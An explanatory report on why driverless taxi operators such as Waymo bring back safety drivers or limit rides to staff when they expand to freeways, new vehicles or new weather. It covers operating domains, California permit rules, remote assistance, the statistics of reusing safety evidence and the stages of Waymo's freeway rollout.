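# When driverless taxi operators bring back supervision for freeways, new vehicles and new weather

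## Driverless service, its limits and the stages of supervision

A robotaxi is a taxi that a computer drives, with nobody behind the wheel. Passengers hail it with a phone app. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had 13 operating areas in the United States in November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). When companies that already run driverless taxis add a new kind of road, a new model of car, a new kind of weather or a destination such as an airport, they often put a trained employee back behind the wheel, or let only their own staff ride, before they admit the public.

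### The operational design domain

No driverless car is allowed to drive everywhere. Engineers call the conditions in which a given driving system can properly work its operational design domain, or domain for short. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, uses the definition from the engineering society SAE. The definition covers weather, place, time of day and road features.

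California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars in the state, publishes the domain it has approved for each company. Its *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* (2025) lists Nuro, a maker of small driverless vehicles, as approved for commercial operation in two counties at 25 to 35 miles per hour, at any time of day, in light rain and in light to moderate fog. Nuro's approved domain therefore excludes freeways and snow.

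Waymo's domain is far wider. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a regulatory filing from August, lists freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and every hour, in all rain and fog. The only weather exception rules out driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Waymo describes two configurations of the same car, with and without a trained driver, and California lets any company that holds a permit for testing with a safety driver do so on every public road in the state. Waymo can therefore deliberately drive in snow that is outside its driverless domain, as long as an employee is behind the wheel.

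Operating domains grow over time. An earlier California DMV permit limited Waymo's commercial service to parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties and to roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. It allowed service in rain and light fog. By March 2025, the DMV had removed the speed cap and added Los Angeles County.

A company may do less than its permit allows. When Waymo (2018) received permission to test without drivers on roads of up to 65 miles per hour, day and night, it said that it would begin gradually. Its commercial permit covered freeways by March 2025, eight months before it opened freeway rides to the public. State approval to drive on a road therefore does not tell passengers whether a company's driverless cars will take them there.

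Conditions can also change during a trip. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain. A car that encounters conditions outside that domain has to reach what the rules call a minimal risk condition, which means a stable stop. If a trained driver is aboard a Waymo, the system also alerts that person, who can take over and finish the trip, but this isn't possible when the driver's seat is empty.

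### From mapping to open service

Companies usually expand a service's operating domain in stages. The table lists the stages in their common order and shows who inside the car bears the risk at each one, though other road users bear it at every stage.

| Stage | Who drives | Who is in the car | Who can take the wheel at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving for data | A trained employee | That employee, sometimes a colleague | The employee, who is already driving |
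| Supervised operation | The system | A specialist behind the wheel, sometimes with passengers | The specialist |
| Employee-only riding | The system | Staff, sometimes their guests | Nobody |
| Selected public riders | The system | Members of the public whom the company has admitted | Nobody |
| Open service | The system | Anyone with the app | Nobody |

Waymo's arrival in Minneapolis followed the stages in the first two rows of the table. In Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025), a company spokesman said that people would first drive the cars themselves to map the city and collect data, then let the system drive "with a trained human specialist in the driver's seat". Waymo calls this employee an autonomous specialist, while other companies use the terms safety driver or test operator.

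California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a test driver as someone who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and can take physical control immediately. Waymo lets its drivers take control at any time at their discretion and says they are more likely to do so in unusual traffic. The protection depends on the driver's attention, but it covers everyone near the car.

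The company also does much of its validation at this stage, which means gathering evidence that the system is safe enough for the new domain. Waymo's *Safe routine ready autonomous driving in new cities* (2025) describes how the company compares the car's driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the system where necessary.

In the next stage, the specialist leaves the car and company employees ride without one. In March 2022, a Waymo car with an empty driver's seat picked up one of the company's engineers in San Francisco for the trip to work, as Waymo announced in *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*. Waymo still starts with employees, and its July post *From the road* (2026) said that driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would at first be only for them.

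For people outside the car, this is the biggest step in the table. Both the system and the specialist can spot a cyclist near a supervised car, but only the system can spot one near an employee-only car, just as when the car carries paying customers. Limiting rides to staff spares the public the risks of being a passenger and probably reduces total exposure by keeping the number of trips down, but it doesn't make any given trip safer for cyclists.

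The last two stages change who can ride and how many. By August 2023 more than a thousand people could take driverless trips across all of San Francisco, and Waymo (2023) promised to extend this to everyone over time. In November 2025 the company announced that driverless cars would start operating in Dallas within weeks, and on 4 August Waymo (2026) opened the service there to anyone with the app.

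Launches do not always follow this order. When Waymo gave its employees their first driverless rides in San Francisco, members of the public had already been riding there for six months through its Trusted Tester programme, with a specialist behind the wheel. Removing the specialist and admitting the public are separate decisions, and a company can do either first.

### Why a remote assistant is not a driver

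Driverless cars still get help from staff in offices that may be thousands of miles away. California's rules distinguish remote assistants, who give the car information or advice, from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate it in real time.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that assistants for the company's driverless trucks "cannot remotely drive an Aurora vehicle". Waymo replied that its assistants answer questions a car sends when it meets something ambiguous, but do not watch the cars. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and can reject the answer. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way from American centres and 250 from those in the Philippines, but the whole exchange takes seconds because a person must look and respond. At 65 miles per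 hour, a car covers about 95 feet per second. Waymo therefore says that these requests are not meant to help avoid collisions.

Waymo's staffing figures fit that account. The company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. If every car were out, each assistant would have more than 40 to look after and could not give each one anything like a specialist's continuous attention.

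Some tools come closer to driving. One Waymo tool lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, though as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office produced from the inquiry. Both speeds are too slow for moving freeway traffic.

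A specialist behind the wheel can respond faster than a remote assistant, but perhaps the more important difference is that the specialist can act on a danger the system has missed. A remote assistant learns only of situations the system flags as doubtful, so the assistant isn't alerted when the system makes a mistake with high confidence.

Even when the car asks for help, the answer can be wrong. Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This is good evidence against relying too heavily on the car's ability to refuse bad advice, though a single case doesn't show how often that ability fails. All seven companies declined to tell the senator how often their cars receive remote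 help. Waymo said only that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a person answers.

The senator's report also stresses signal delay, on the ground that milliseconds count when a car is in danger. They would count for a remote driver, but for an assistant who needs seconds to read the scene, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than whether the advice is right.

### Supervision for the change, driverless service for the rest

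When a robotaxi company brings back supervision, it usually does so only for the new part of its service and leaves the existing service unchanged. In March 2022, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in the eastern suburbs of Phoenix, as it had since 2020, while preparing to start in Downtown Phoenix with specialists behind the wheel and employees in the back. It took the same approach with a new vehicle in July 2026, when it began to run the Hyundai IONIQ 5, one of two new models for its sixth-generation driving system, with specialists aboard. At the time, anyone could hail its older cars without a driver in more than ten cities.

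California's testing rules, which the state revised in April 2026, follow this pattern. A company that already tests without drivers must apply again before it adds a new type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, enters a new area, changes its hours, lifts a restriction such as one on weather, or brings in a different make or model of vehicle. Before applying, most companies must drive 25,000 miles with a test driver throughout the domain concerned. The rules treat a new vehicle like the other changes, even though the domain itself, including its roads and weather, stays the same.

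A large operator can easily drive the legal minimum mileage. Waymo's fleet was covering more than 4 million driverless miles a week in February 2026, or about 25,000 miles an hour. The legal minimum is therefore unlikely to be the reason if supervised stages last for months.

Supervised operation is also easy to confuse with two other kinds of caution. With employee-only riding, the cars run driverless in the new domain but carry only employees. Withdrawal ends service in the domain for all passengers, as happened with Waymo's freeway service in November 2026. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California DMV added a freeway restriction to the company's permit on 11 November after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami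 and Austin, bringing the total to five of its 13 areas. It kept its cars running on ordinary streets in all of them.

Supervised driving can continue where driverless service has been withdrawn. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the order bars Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways". Read literally, that wording does not bar cars with a specialist behind the wheel. The state's testing rules also treat withdrawal and supervision as separate measures. The DMV can remove a road type or a kind of weather from a company's domain, or it can require a test driver in the car under certain conditions.

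Some driverless cars may use freeways only if everyone aboard works for the company, as on the trips Waymo ran before it opened freeway service to the public. These trips are harder to classify because an employee is in the car, though not behind the wheel. The California definitions describe a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, who may only summon it or enter a destination. An engineer in the back seat fits that description and can do no more than a customer could if the car misjudges a merge, so the trip is unsupervised.

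Driverless operation on a road is still a trial while the company is gathering evidence and has not yet opened that road to customers. California's rules allow driverless trials, since a car can count as a test vehicle whether or not anyone aboard is monitoring it. If a company's commercial permit already covers freeways, the company itself decides whether to exclude public riders from freeway trips, and it can start admitting them without asking the state.

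The answer would be less clear if the employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button that stops the car. The DMV's list of possible restrictions allows for such a person, since it includes "support personnel" as well as test drivers. The employee could stop the car but not steer it, and a sudden stop may be the wrong response on a freeway. The car would still be driverless, but it would have one more safeguard than when the engineer rides in the back.

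## Why a good record in one domain may not carry over to another

The argument for putting specialists back in the car when the road, the weather or the vehicle changes has four premises:

1. The company earned its safety record under particular conditions.
2. The change brings hazards that were rare or absent under those conditions.
3. The record is therefore weak evidence of how the system will handle them.
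4. A person behind the wheel lowers the risk while the company gathers better evidence.

All four are plausible, but none is beyond dispute, and the argument is much better for some changes than for others.

### How the mix of situations changes the risk

Permits describe a domain by its limits, such as which roads, top speed and weather are allowed. They don't state how often each condition occurs, which strongly affects risk. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) therefore treats a domain as a probability distribution over driving scenarios. It compares a city in autumn and winter with the same city in spring and summer. The roads are the same and both periods have rain and darkness, but in different proportions, so the chance of failure in a randomly chosen scenario can also differ.

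The overall failure rate is then a weighted average. If a share pᵢ of the miles falls in situation i, and the system fails there at a rate fᵢ, the total is:

R = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

In an invented example, a driverless system fails 0.1 times per million miles on dry streets by day and 10 times per million miles in heavy rain at night. The company expands from a place where driving in heavy rain at night makes up 0.1% of its miles to one where such driving makes up 5%.

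| Situation | Failures per million miles in it | Share of miles, old place | Contribution, old place | Share of miles, new place | Contribution, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.10 | 95% | 0.095 |
| B | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Total | | 100% | about 0.11 | 100% | about 0.60 |

Total failures rise more than fivefold in the new place, even though the software is the same. Situation B causes 84% of them there, up from about 9% in the old place.

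The company would also have had little chance of noticing B's danger from the old total. If B were no more dangerous than A, the old total would have been 0.10 failures per million miles instead of 0.11. Over 100 million miles, that is 10 failures instead of 11, and chance alone often produces a bigger gap. In the new place, the company would expect 10 failures over the same distance if B were no more dangerous than A, and about 60 with B as dangerous as it is.

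Real cities differ in this way. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a paper by Waymo staff, note that a software release may cover rain up to the same intensity everywhere, while actual rainfall varies from city to city. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a manufacturer that keeps updating its estimate of the shares with data from its cars. When the cars reach a new city, the manufacturer has to revise the shares, recalculate the risk and perhaps test again.

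The formula also separates changes that California's testing rules treat alike. A move to a rainier city alters the shares but not the failure rates, so a company that knows how often its system fails in the rain can reweight its old record for the new city. A new base car on the same streets leaves the shares unchanged but may shift any of the failure rates, because its brakes, dimensions and sensor positions are different, and reweighting the old record can't correct for that.

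The formula does not account for severity, and a failure at 65 miles per hour can do far more harm than one at 25. Multiplying each term by the average harm per failure would correct for this. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, write that the company gives the greatest weight in its analysis to the most severe events, including those that would injure people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

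### One driver for every city

Operators can dispute the premise that a record applies only to the conditions in which they earned it. If one system drives all the cars, it can use what it learned in one city in the next, and the same might be true of new vehicles and weather. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the Waymo Driver as "constantly learning, becoming smarter, more capable, and expanding into new environments".

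Much of what a driverless system learns in one city must carry over to another. Predicting whether a cyclist will swerve, for example, is largely the same problem in Dallas as in Phoenix, and it would be odd to treat a system with years of practice as a beginner in every new city.

But a system can improve without anyone having shown that it is good enough. Learning also makes the old record weaker evidence in one respect, because the software that drove those miles differs slightly from the software that will drive the next ones. Favarò and colleagues (2025) use data from earlier releases only where those releases "remain behaviorally relevant", and accept that different kinds of data may justify different degrees of confidence. Waymo says it repeats the analysis behind its initial readiness decision before releasing safety-relevant software updates, entering brand new areas or introducing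 new vehicle platforms.

Simulation gives the operators a better argument, because they can start collecting evidence about a new domain without sending cars into it. As Webb and colleagues describe, Waymo can run new software against logs of past drives, build scenarios from scratch and stage others on a test track. It can then estimate how the system would perform without a driver in a particular domain before removing the driver there. But a simulator has to be checked against reality, and Waymo relies on road driving for that. Simulated evidence about a new domain is therefore only as reliable as the real driving used to check it, and there may be very little of that at first.

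### Hazards the fleet has already met

The premise about new hazards is less convincing for a large fleet than for a small one. Waymo drives more than 4 million driverless miles a week, so a situation that makes up only 0.1% of its driving still accounts for about 200,000 miles a year. At the invented failure rates above, Waymo would see about two failures a year in situation B and 21 in situation A. Anyone who sorted the failures by situation would soon suspect that B was much worse per mile, perhaps well before Waymo moved to a place where B is common.

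A good driving record is evidence that cars can handle a hazard only if they encountered that hazard. Snow-covered roads are outside Waymo's driverless domain, so even a vast number of driverless miles provides almost no evidence of how its cars handle them.

Someone also has to think of the right conditions to sort the driving record by. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that the industry's safety vocabulary emphasizes hazards that engineers have specifically identified and carries over assumptions from vehicles with human supervision. They argue that removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns, partly because vehicles in the open world keep meeting situations that nobody listed.

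One of Waymo's release criteria partly addresses this problem by considering how quickly its engineers are still discovering new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A steady flow of discoveries in a new domain is good evidence that more remain to be found. A lull is harder to interpret, since the cars may simply not have driven there enough.

### What the old miles are worth

An operator's old record may still be useful even if a new domain brings new hazards. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues complain that assessors tend to either reuse old evidence in full or throw it away. Reusing it in full can make them overconfident, and throwing it away wastes information that cost a lot to collect.

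Their alternative starts from the probability that a system gets through n scenarios without a failure, which is (1 − x)ⁿ if it fails in a given scenario with probability x. A run of 1,000 clean scenarios has about a 90% chance if x is one in 10,000, but almost no chance if x is one in 100, so a clean run makes the lower failure rate more credible.

To apply that evidence to a new domain, the assessor needs a belief about how the two domains are related. In the paper's numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that the new domain is no worse than the old one. The assessor is also 80% confident, before seeing any driving, that the chance of failure in each domain is at most one in 10,000 scenarios. Many probability distributions fit those beliefs, so the method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer.

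With 200 clean scenarios in the new domain and none from the old one, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the system fails in at most one in 1,000 scenarios in the new domain. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old domain raises that confidence to about 89.9%. By the paper's estimate, about 120 more clean scenarios in the new domain would raise it by the same amount, so an old scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new one. Past a certain point, more driving in the old domain hardly helps, because the remaining doubt concerns the link between the domains.

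This is a good objection to the claim that an old record counts for little, but it applies mainly to changes that make driving no harder. The paper justifies its 90% by supposing that adverse scenarios fall from 14% of driving to 9%. A company taking its cars from dry streets into snow would expect adverse scenarios to become more common. The figures are also only illustrative, since one crash in every thousand scenarios would be a very poor record for a robotaxi.

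The example also keeps the system fixed, so it does not cover a new vehicle. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the same family of methods to a new version of a self-driving car and to an unchanged car in a new environment. In both cases, the assessor has to justify a belief about how the failure rate before the change relates to the rate after it. For a new base car, that belief would have to come from tests of the car itself.

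### What a specialist adds

The remaining premise is that a person behind the wheel makes the new driving safer. An attentive specialist can stop some failures from becoming crashes, but it is hard to say how many. In the invented example, the specialist would have to stop about four in five to bring the risk per mile in the new place down to the old driverless level, not counting any mistakes the specialist adds.

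The published safety arguments are of little help here. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, excludes whether human supervisors are alert and effective, as well as road tests of prototypes to the extent that their safety depends on a supervisor (UL, 2023). *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) similarly limits Waymo's safety case to service without a driver and refers readers to a separate publication on testing with specialists. Waymo does have a fatigue management programme for its specialists, which suggests that it takes the problem of attention seriously.

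A company could also limit the risk by keeping a driverless trial small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which ties staged deployment to cautious predictions of how long the cars will run without a failure. The company limits its early exposure, and each stretch of safe driving supports a more confident prediction. In the invented example, the expected number of failures in situation B would be 0.1 over 10,000 driverless miles and 10 over a million.

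A small trial is a serious alternative to supervision, but like employee-only riding, it limits the likely number of crashes without making any single mile safer. A company that is very unsure how its system will behave has reason to use a specialist as well.

Supervision also complicates the evidence, because when a specialist takes over, nobody sees what the system would have done next. Takeovers often happen at the moments that matter most. Waymo simulates the rest of the event. Webb and colleagues consider this method highly credible because the software under test was driving for the vast majority of the time, but they acknowledge a fair degree of uncertainty about how other people would have reacted. A company's estimate of the crashes it avoided therefore depends partly on its model of how people behave, however many supervised miles it drives.

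### How Waymo decides that it is ready

Waymo's standard for release is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from automotive safety standards. Some risk may remain under this standard if society would not find it unacceptable in the circumstances, but the phrase by itself doesn't set a numerical limit.

According to Webb and colleagues, Waymo needs a new readiness decision for any software upgrade, major hardware change, move from supervised to driverless driving or significant expansion of the domain. A car approved for residential streets with a 25 mph limit may need further approval for roads with mixed speeds. Waymo examines readiness most closely when it removes the specialist supervising the car, because this takes away one of its protections.

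Favarò and colleagues (2023) define the subject of a review by the vehicle's configuration, how the company operates it, the domain and the scale of deployment. A change in scale alone can therefore matter, even if the cars stay on the same streets.

According to the 2025 paper, senior managers on a steering committee recommend targets for the release, and a Safety Board approves them before the evaluation begins. The specialists responsible for each method of assessment then report on how the release performed. The committee considers their reports together and drafts a recommendation, and the board decides. No criterion formally outranks the others, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

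The paper describes all twelve criteria but leaves out the targets and benchmarks for passing them.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | What remains unpublished in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the remedies | The risk target for each hazard |
| Cybersecurity | The chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it would do | The level of risk that counts as substantial |
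| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test for each requirement | The boundary of "very low" risk |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver | Minimum passing scores |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers | The result needed to pass |
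| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving, including near high-speed routes | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in actual or simulated driving | Passing scores and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets for each context |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury | The frequency cut-off, which appears only as "X%" |
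| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome | The rule for which bugs are in scope |
| Risk management | Progress on known risks above "very low" | Time limits for resolving them |
| Field safety | Monitoring for new dangers after release | The point at which Waymo suspends service |

Favarò and colleagues (2025) say the numbers are missing because industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. They also refer readers to other publications on how Waymo sets targets for some of its methods, including one on the reference driver for collision avoidance, a model of an unimpaired person whose eyes are on the conflict. The need for agreement is a sensible reason not to propose an industry-wide standard, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish every target it already applies to itself. For collision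 avoidance, the 2020 paper says outright that the specific scenarios and metrics are proprietary.

When Waymo expands from city streets to freeways, separate reviews check whether its operations and incident response can support the new service. Waymo may also arrange special reviews for a new set of sensors or a new base vehicle. Outsiders therefore know that a freeway launch gets more scrutiny than a routine update, but they don't know what collision rate Waymo predicted for it or how much of the evidence came from slower roads.

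The board decides whether to approve a release and how it will go ahead. It can exclude a condition such as denser fog, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage or divide the permitted miles among cities. Dividing the miles lets Waymo choose some of the shares in the formula, so it can keep most of the driving where its evidence is best while it gathers evidence in newer places.

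### What UL 4600 requires when something changes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, and it is where an operator can explain why old evidence still applies. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, warn that a change to a system's design, operation or environment can invalidate evidence, and that the effect may not be obvious. A test result may support one claim, which supports another several steps away. They propose automatically highlighting some of the places where a change affects the argument. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* adds that engineers first need a model of the domain, along with the safety documents that depend on it.

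*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the safety case as a living document that the developer reviews and reissues after each design change. It also notes that leaving a system alone may be riskier than updating it, for instance when someone has found a critical flaw. A long supervised stage for every change would delay repairs as well as expansions.

UL's standard covers updates and upgrades, and changes in the environment that may affect the domain, such as new types of object or new behaviour on the road. A company can exclude a difficult condition from its domain, but it must argue that the exclusion doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk.

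The standard gives the example of a car whose domain excludes snow but which may still meet unexpected snowfall during a trip. The company might argue in its safety case that the car can stop in its lane, and that snow is so rare where it operates that the added risk from an occasional stop is acceptable. That argument depends on how often it snows, so it might hold in Phoenix and fail in Minneapolis for the same car.

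Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes UL 4600, states that the standard contains no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable levels of risk. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer, and that the developer need not show the safety case to anyone outside the company. A company can therefore conform to UL 4600 without disclosing why it believes that a record from one set of roads applies to another.

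## Freeways: from employee rides to public service

Waymo carried paying passengers without a driver on city streets for about five years before it let the public ride on freeways. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), the company uses the same software and sensors on freeways as on city streets.

### What a freeway changes

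A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car has 3.4 times as much at 65 miles per hour as at 35. Its braking distance grows in the same proportion. The table assumes that the brakes act after one second and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second on a dry road, or by 4 on a wet one.

| | 35 mph | 65 mph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance, dry road | 109 feet | 293 feet | 2.7 |
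| Stopping distance, wet road | 152 feet | 442 feet | 2.9 |
| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 513 feet | 953 feet | 1.9 |
| Energy of the car | 1 unit | 3.4 units | 3.4 |

On a dry road, the slower car stops just short of an obstacle 109 feet ahead. The faster car has barely begun to brake when it hits the obstacle at about 63 miles per hour.

To predict what will happen in 10 seconds, a car at freeway speed must also sense what is happening much farther down the road, according to the Cornell researcher Wendy Ju, who is quoted in *Waymo says its self-driving taxis will take customers on freeways*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News report.

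Merging adds time pressure because the car's lane is about to end, whereas a car at a junction in town can usually wait for a gap. If the merging car joins at 45 miles per hour in front of one doing 65, the gap between them shrinks by 29 feet every second.

When something fails, a robotaxi in town can often pull over within a block. On a freeway, Waymo's cars are meant to take an exit and find a safe spot on a nearby road. If the exit is two miles away, the parts of the system that still work have to drive the car safely for nearly two minutes at 65 miles per hour. A car that can't get that far has to stop on the shoulder or in a lane, with fast traffic coming up behind it.

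In other respects freeways are easier than streets. They have fewer pedestrians, as Ju noted, and cars in neighboring lanes travel in the same direction. An NBC reporter rode in a Waymo for 40 minutes on Northern California freeways without incident. The car merged, kept its distance, handled congestion and avoided a driver who tried to cross a solid line at an exit.

A ride like that shows that the system can handle ordinary driving, but it provides almost no evidence of how the system would handle rare emergencies. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made this distinction in Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" when there is no human backup and the service is large.

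Mastery takes a long time to demonstrate because dangerous situations can be rare. Suppose, for example, that a dangerous situation the system can't handle comes up on average once in every 10 million freeway miles. A company would have about a 61% chance of finishing a 5-million-mile trial without meeting it. Over 100 million miles, the company would expect to meet it ten times.

Waymo said in July 2025 that it had passed 100 million driverless miles, but it had driven far fewer miles on freeways. *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, its launch announcement, reported only "millions of miles" of freeway driving with employees and guests. This difference is the best reason for treating freeways as a new domain. The city record was good evidence that the system could recognise vehicles and predict what their drivers would do, but it included hardly any high-speed merges or breakdowns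 in fast traffic.

### The first three cities

Dolgov said Waymo had been targeting freeways since Google started its self-driving project in 2009, according to *In U.S. first, pioneering Mountain View robotaxi company Waymo*. For most of the years since, its cars drove on freeways only with a person behind the wheel.

On 8 January 2024, Waymo announced in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* that it planned to remove the specialist from its freeway cars in Phoenix and let employees hail them. It had already driven millions of freeway miles in cars and heavy trucks with a specialist present, and had increased its freeway tests with passenger cars over the previous year. *Waymo testing driverless robotaxis on Phoenix's highways* (Crowe, 2024) adds that employees could bring guests and that the trips would start outside rush hour.

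Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Waymo extended its driverless freeway rides for employees to San Francisco on 12 August 2024, citing its successful tests in Phoenix. The company again began outside rush hour, with "less than a handful" of vehicles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo to start testing fully autonomous vehicles on San Francisco freeways* (2024).

Waymo turned next to Los Angeles freeways, in late January 2025. The public had been able to ride on the city's streets since November, but Waymo had programmed the cars to keep off freeways. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is getting ready to tackle Los Angeles' freeways* (2025) reported that only employees would ride at first and that the company gave no date for admitting customers.

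Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in all three areas on 12 November 2025. The rides were available at any hour, but only to some of the riders who had asked for them in the app. Those riders got a freeway route only when it was "meaningfully faster", according to Waymo, quoted in KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

Waymo told reporters that employees and their guests had been riding on freeways for more than a year. These driverless trips had begun about 22 months earlier in Phoenix and 15 months earlier in San Francisco, but only a little over nine months earlier in Los Angeles.

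### What Waymo tested

The company used public roads, closed courses and simulation to get enough examples of traffic manoeuvres, system failures, crashes and moves between freeways and ordinary streets, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The company also built artificial scenarios and varied the surroundings and how the car and other road users behaved. It worked out procedures for driverless cars on freeways with the California Highway Patrol.

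Several reports list the hazards Waymo studied:

- cars that cut in aggressively
- construction on the shoulder
- high-speed collisions
- vehicles hydroplaning, which means sliding on a film of water
- flooding and animals on the road
- complex merges and motorcyclists riding between lanes, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*

Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software engineer, told reporters that the company had studied such cases deeply and made sure its system could handle them all. The list is sensible, but it doesn't show outsiders how many variations the engineers tried or how often the system failed. Studying a hazard also doesn't guarantee that the cars will handle similar ones. The list included construction on the shoulder, yet Waymo suspended freeway rides in 2026 because its cars had driven into construction closures, as Sataua reports in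 *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo's cars keep to the posted speed limit except in extraordinary circumstances, even when everyone around them is going faster. *Waymo's Highway Launch*, an investor newsletter from The Road to Autonomy, argues that this may add danger. It cites Solomon's analysis of more than 10,000 highway crashes, which found that vehicles going much slower or much faster than the traffic around them crashed far more often.

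As the newsletter says, a slow car causes passing and lane changes. But the pattern doesn't show that a robotaxi would become safer by speeding. A human driver may be going slowly because he is entering the road, preparing to leave it or having trouble with the car, and any of these could raise the risk apart from the speed itself. A car at 75 miles per hour also carries a third more energy than one at 65, so any crash would probably be worse.

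### Why the public had to wait

Permits explain little of the delay. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger service, approved Waymo's freeway driving in March 2024. A year later, and eight months before the public launch, the company's commercial permit from the DMV already covered freeways too. California's approvals may help explain why Phoenix got driverless freeway trips first, but not why riders there then waited longer than anyone else.

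Waymo's launch of freeway service in all three cities on the same date suggests that it made one decision about its freeway driving as a whole, or that it wanted one large announcement. If it had been waiting mainly for enough local evidence in each city, Phoenix should have opened well before Los Angeles.

Waymo had reason to worry about publicity. When it announced the Phoenix trial, its competitor Cruise had recently halted all its driverless cars in the United States, after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended Cruise's permits. Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways 'in the coming weeks'* contrasted Waymo's cautious plan with what had happened at Cruise. It also cited a 2022 Pew survey in which 63% of American adults said they would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle.

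Waymo used stages well before the Cruise crash in October 2023 and was already increasing its supervised freeway tests that year, so Cruise's troubles can't be the origin of the staged approach, though they may have made Waymo more patient. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other co-chief executive, spoke of managing the psychological effect on riders, who may find it more worrying to give up control at 65 miles per hour than at lower speeds. Employees were also supposed to report on how the trips felt. The trial was therefore partly about comfort, which a company can study with its own staff without exposing nervous customers to hard braking on the freeway.

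Other details, such as the avoidance of rush hour, point to technical caution, because light traffic leaves more room for mistakes. A company that cared only about its image would have had less reason to avoid rush hour, since a crash late in the evening would make headlines just as surely as one at 8 a.m. But the motives overlap, because a stalled robotaxi at rush hour could delay thousands of commuters as well as cause a collision.

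It seems most likely that technical work set most of the timetable and that fear of a public failure gave Waymo little reason to hurry. Outsiders cannot calculate how much each contributed without Waymo's unpublished safety targets.

Srikanth Saripalli, who directs a centre for autonomous vehicles at Texas A&M University, praised Waymo's safety record and rated its technology as good as a human driver. But he pointed out that Waymo "still took" almost a decade to reach a freeway in Phoenix, which has good roads and good weather. He thought the company still had to prove itself outside California and the Sun Belt.

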